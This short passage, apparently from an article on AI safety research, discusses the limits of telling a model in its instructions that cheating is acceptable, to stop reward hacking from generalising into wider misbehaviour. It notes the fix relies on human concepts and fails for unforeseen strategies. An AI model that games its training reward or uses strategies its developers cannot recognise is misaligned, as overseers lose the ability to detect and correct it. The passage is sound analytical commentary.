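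But the team had used human language to give the model the idea of cheating, and the model had already been trained on a large amount of human text. Much longer training could weaken the connection between what a behaviour means to people and how the model generalises from it. The change to the instructions also works only for misbehaviour that developers can describe in advance. If a system learned a successful strategy for which people had no concept, developers wouldn't know how to tell it that the strategy was acceptable, or what to look for in its activations.
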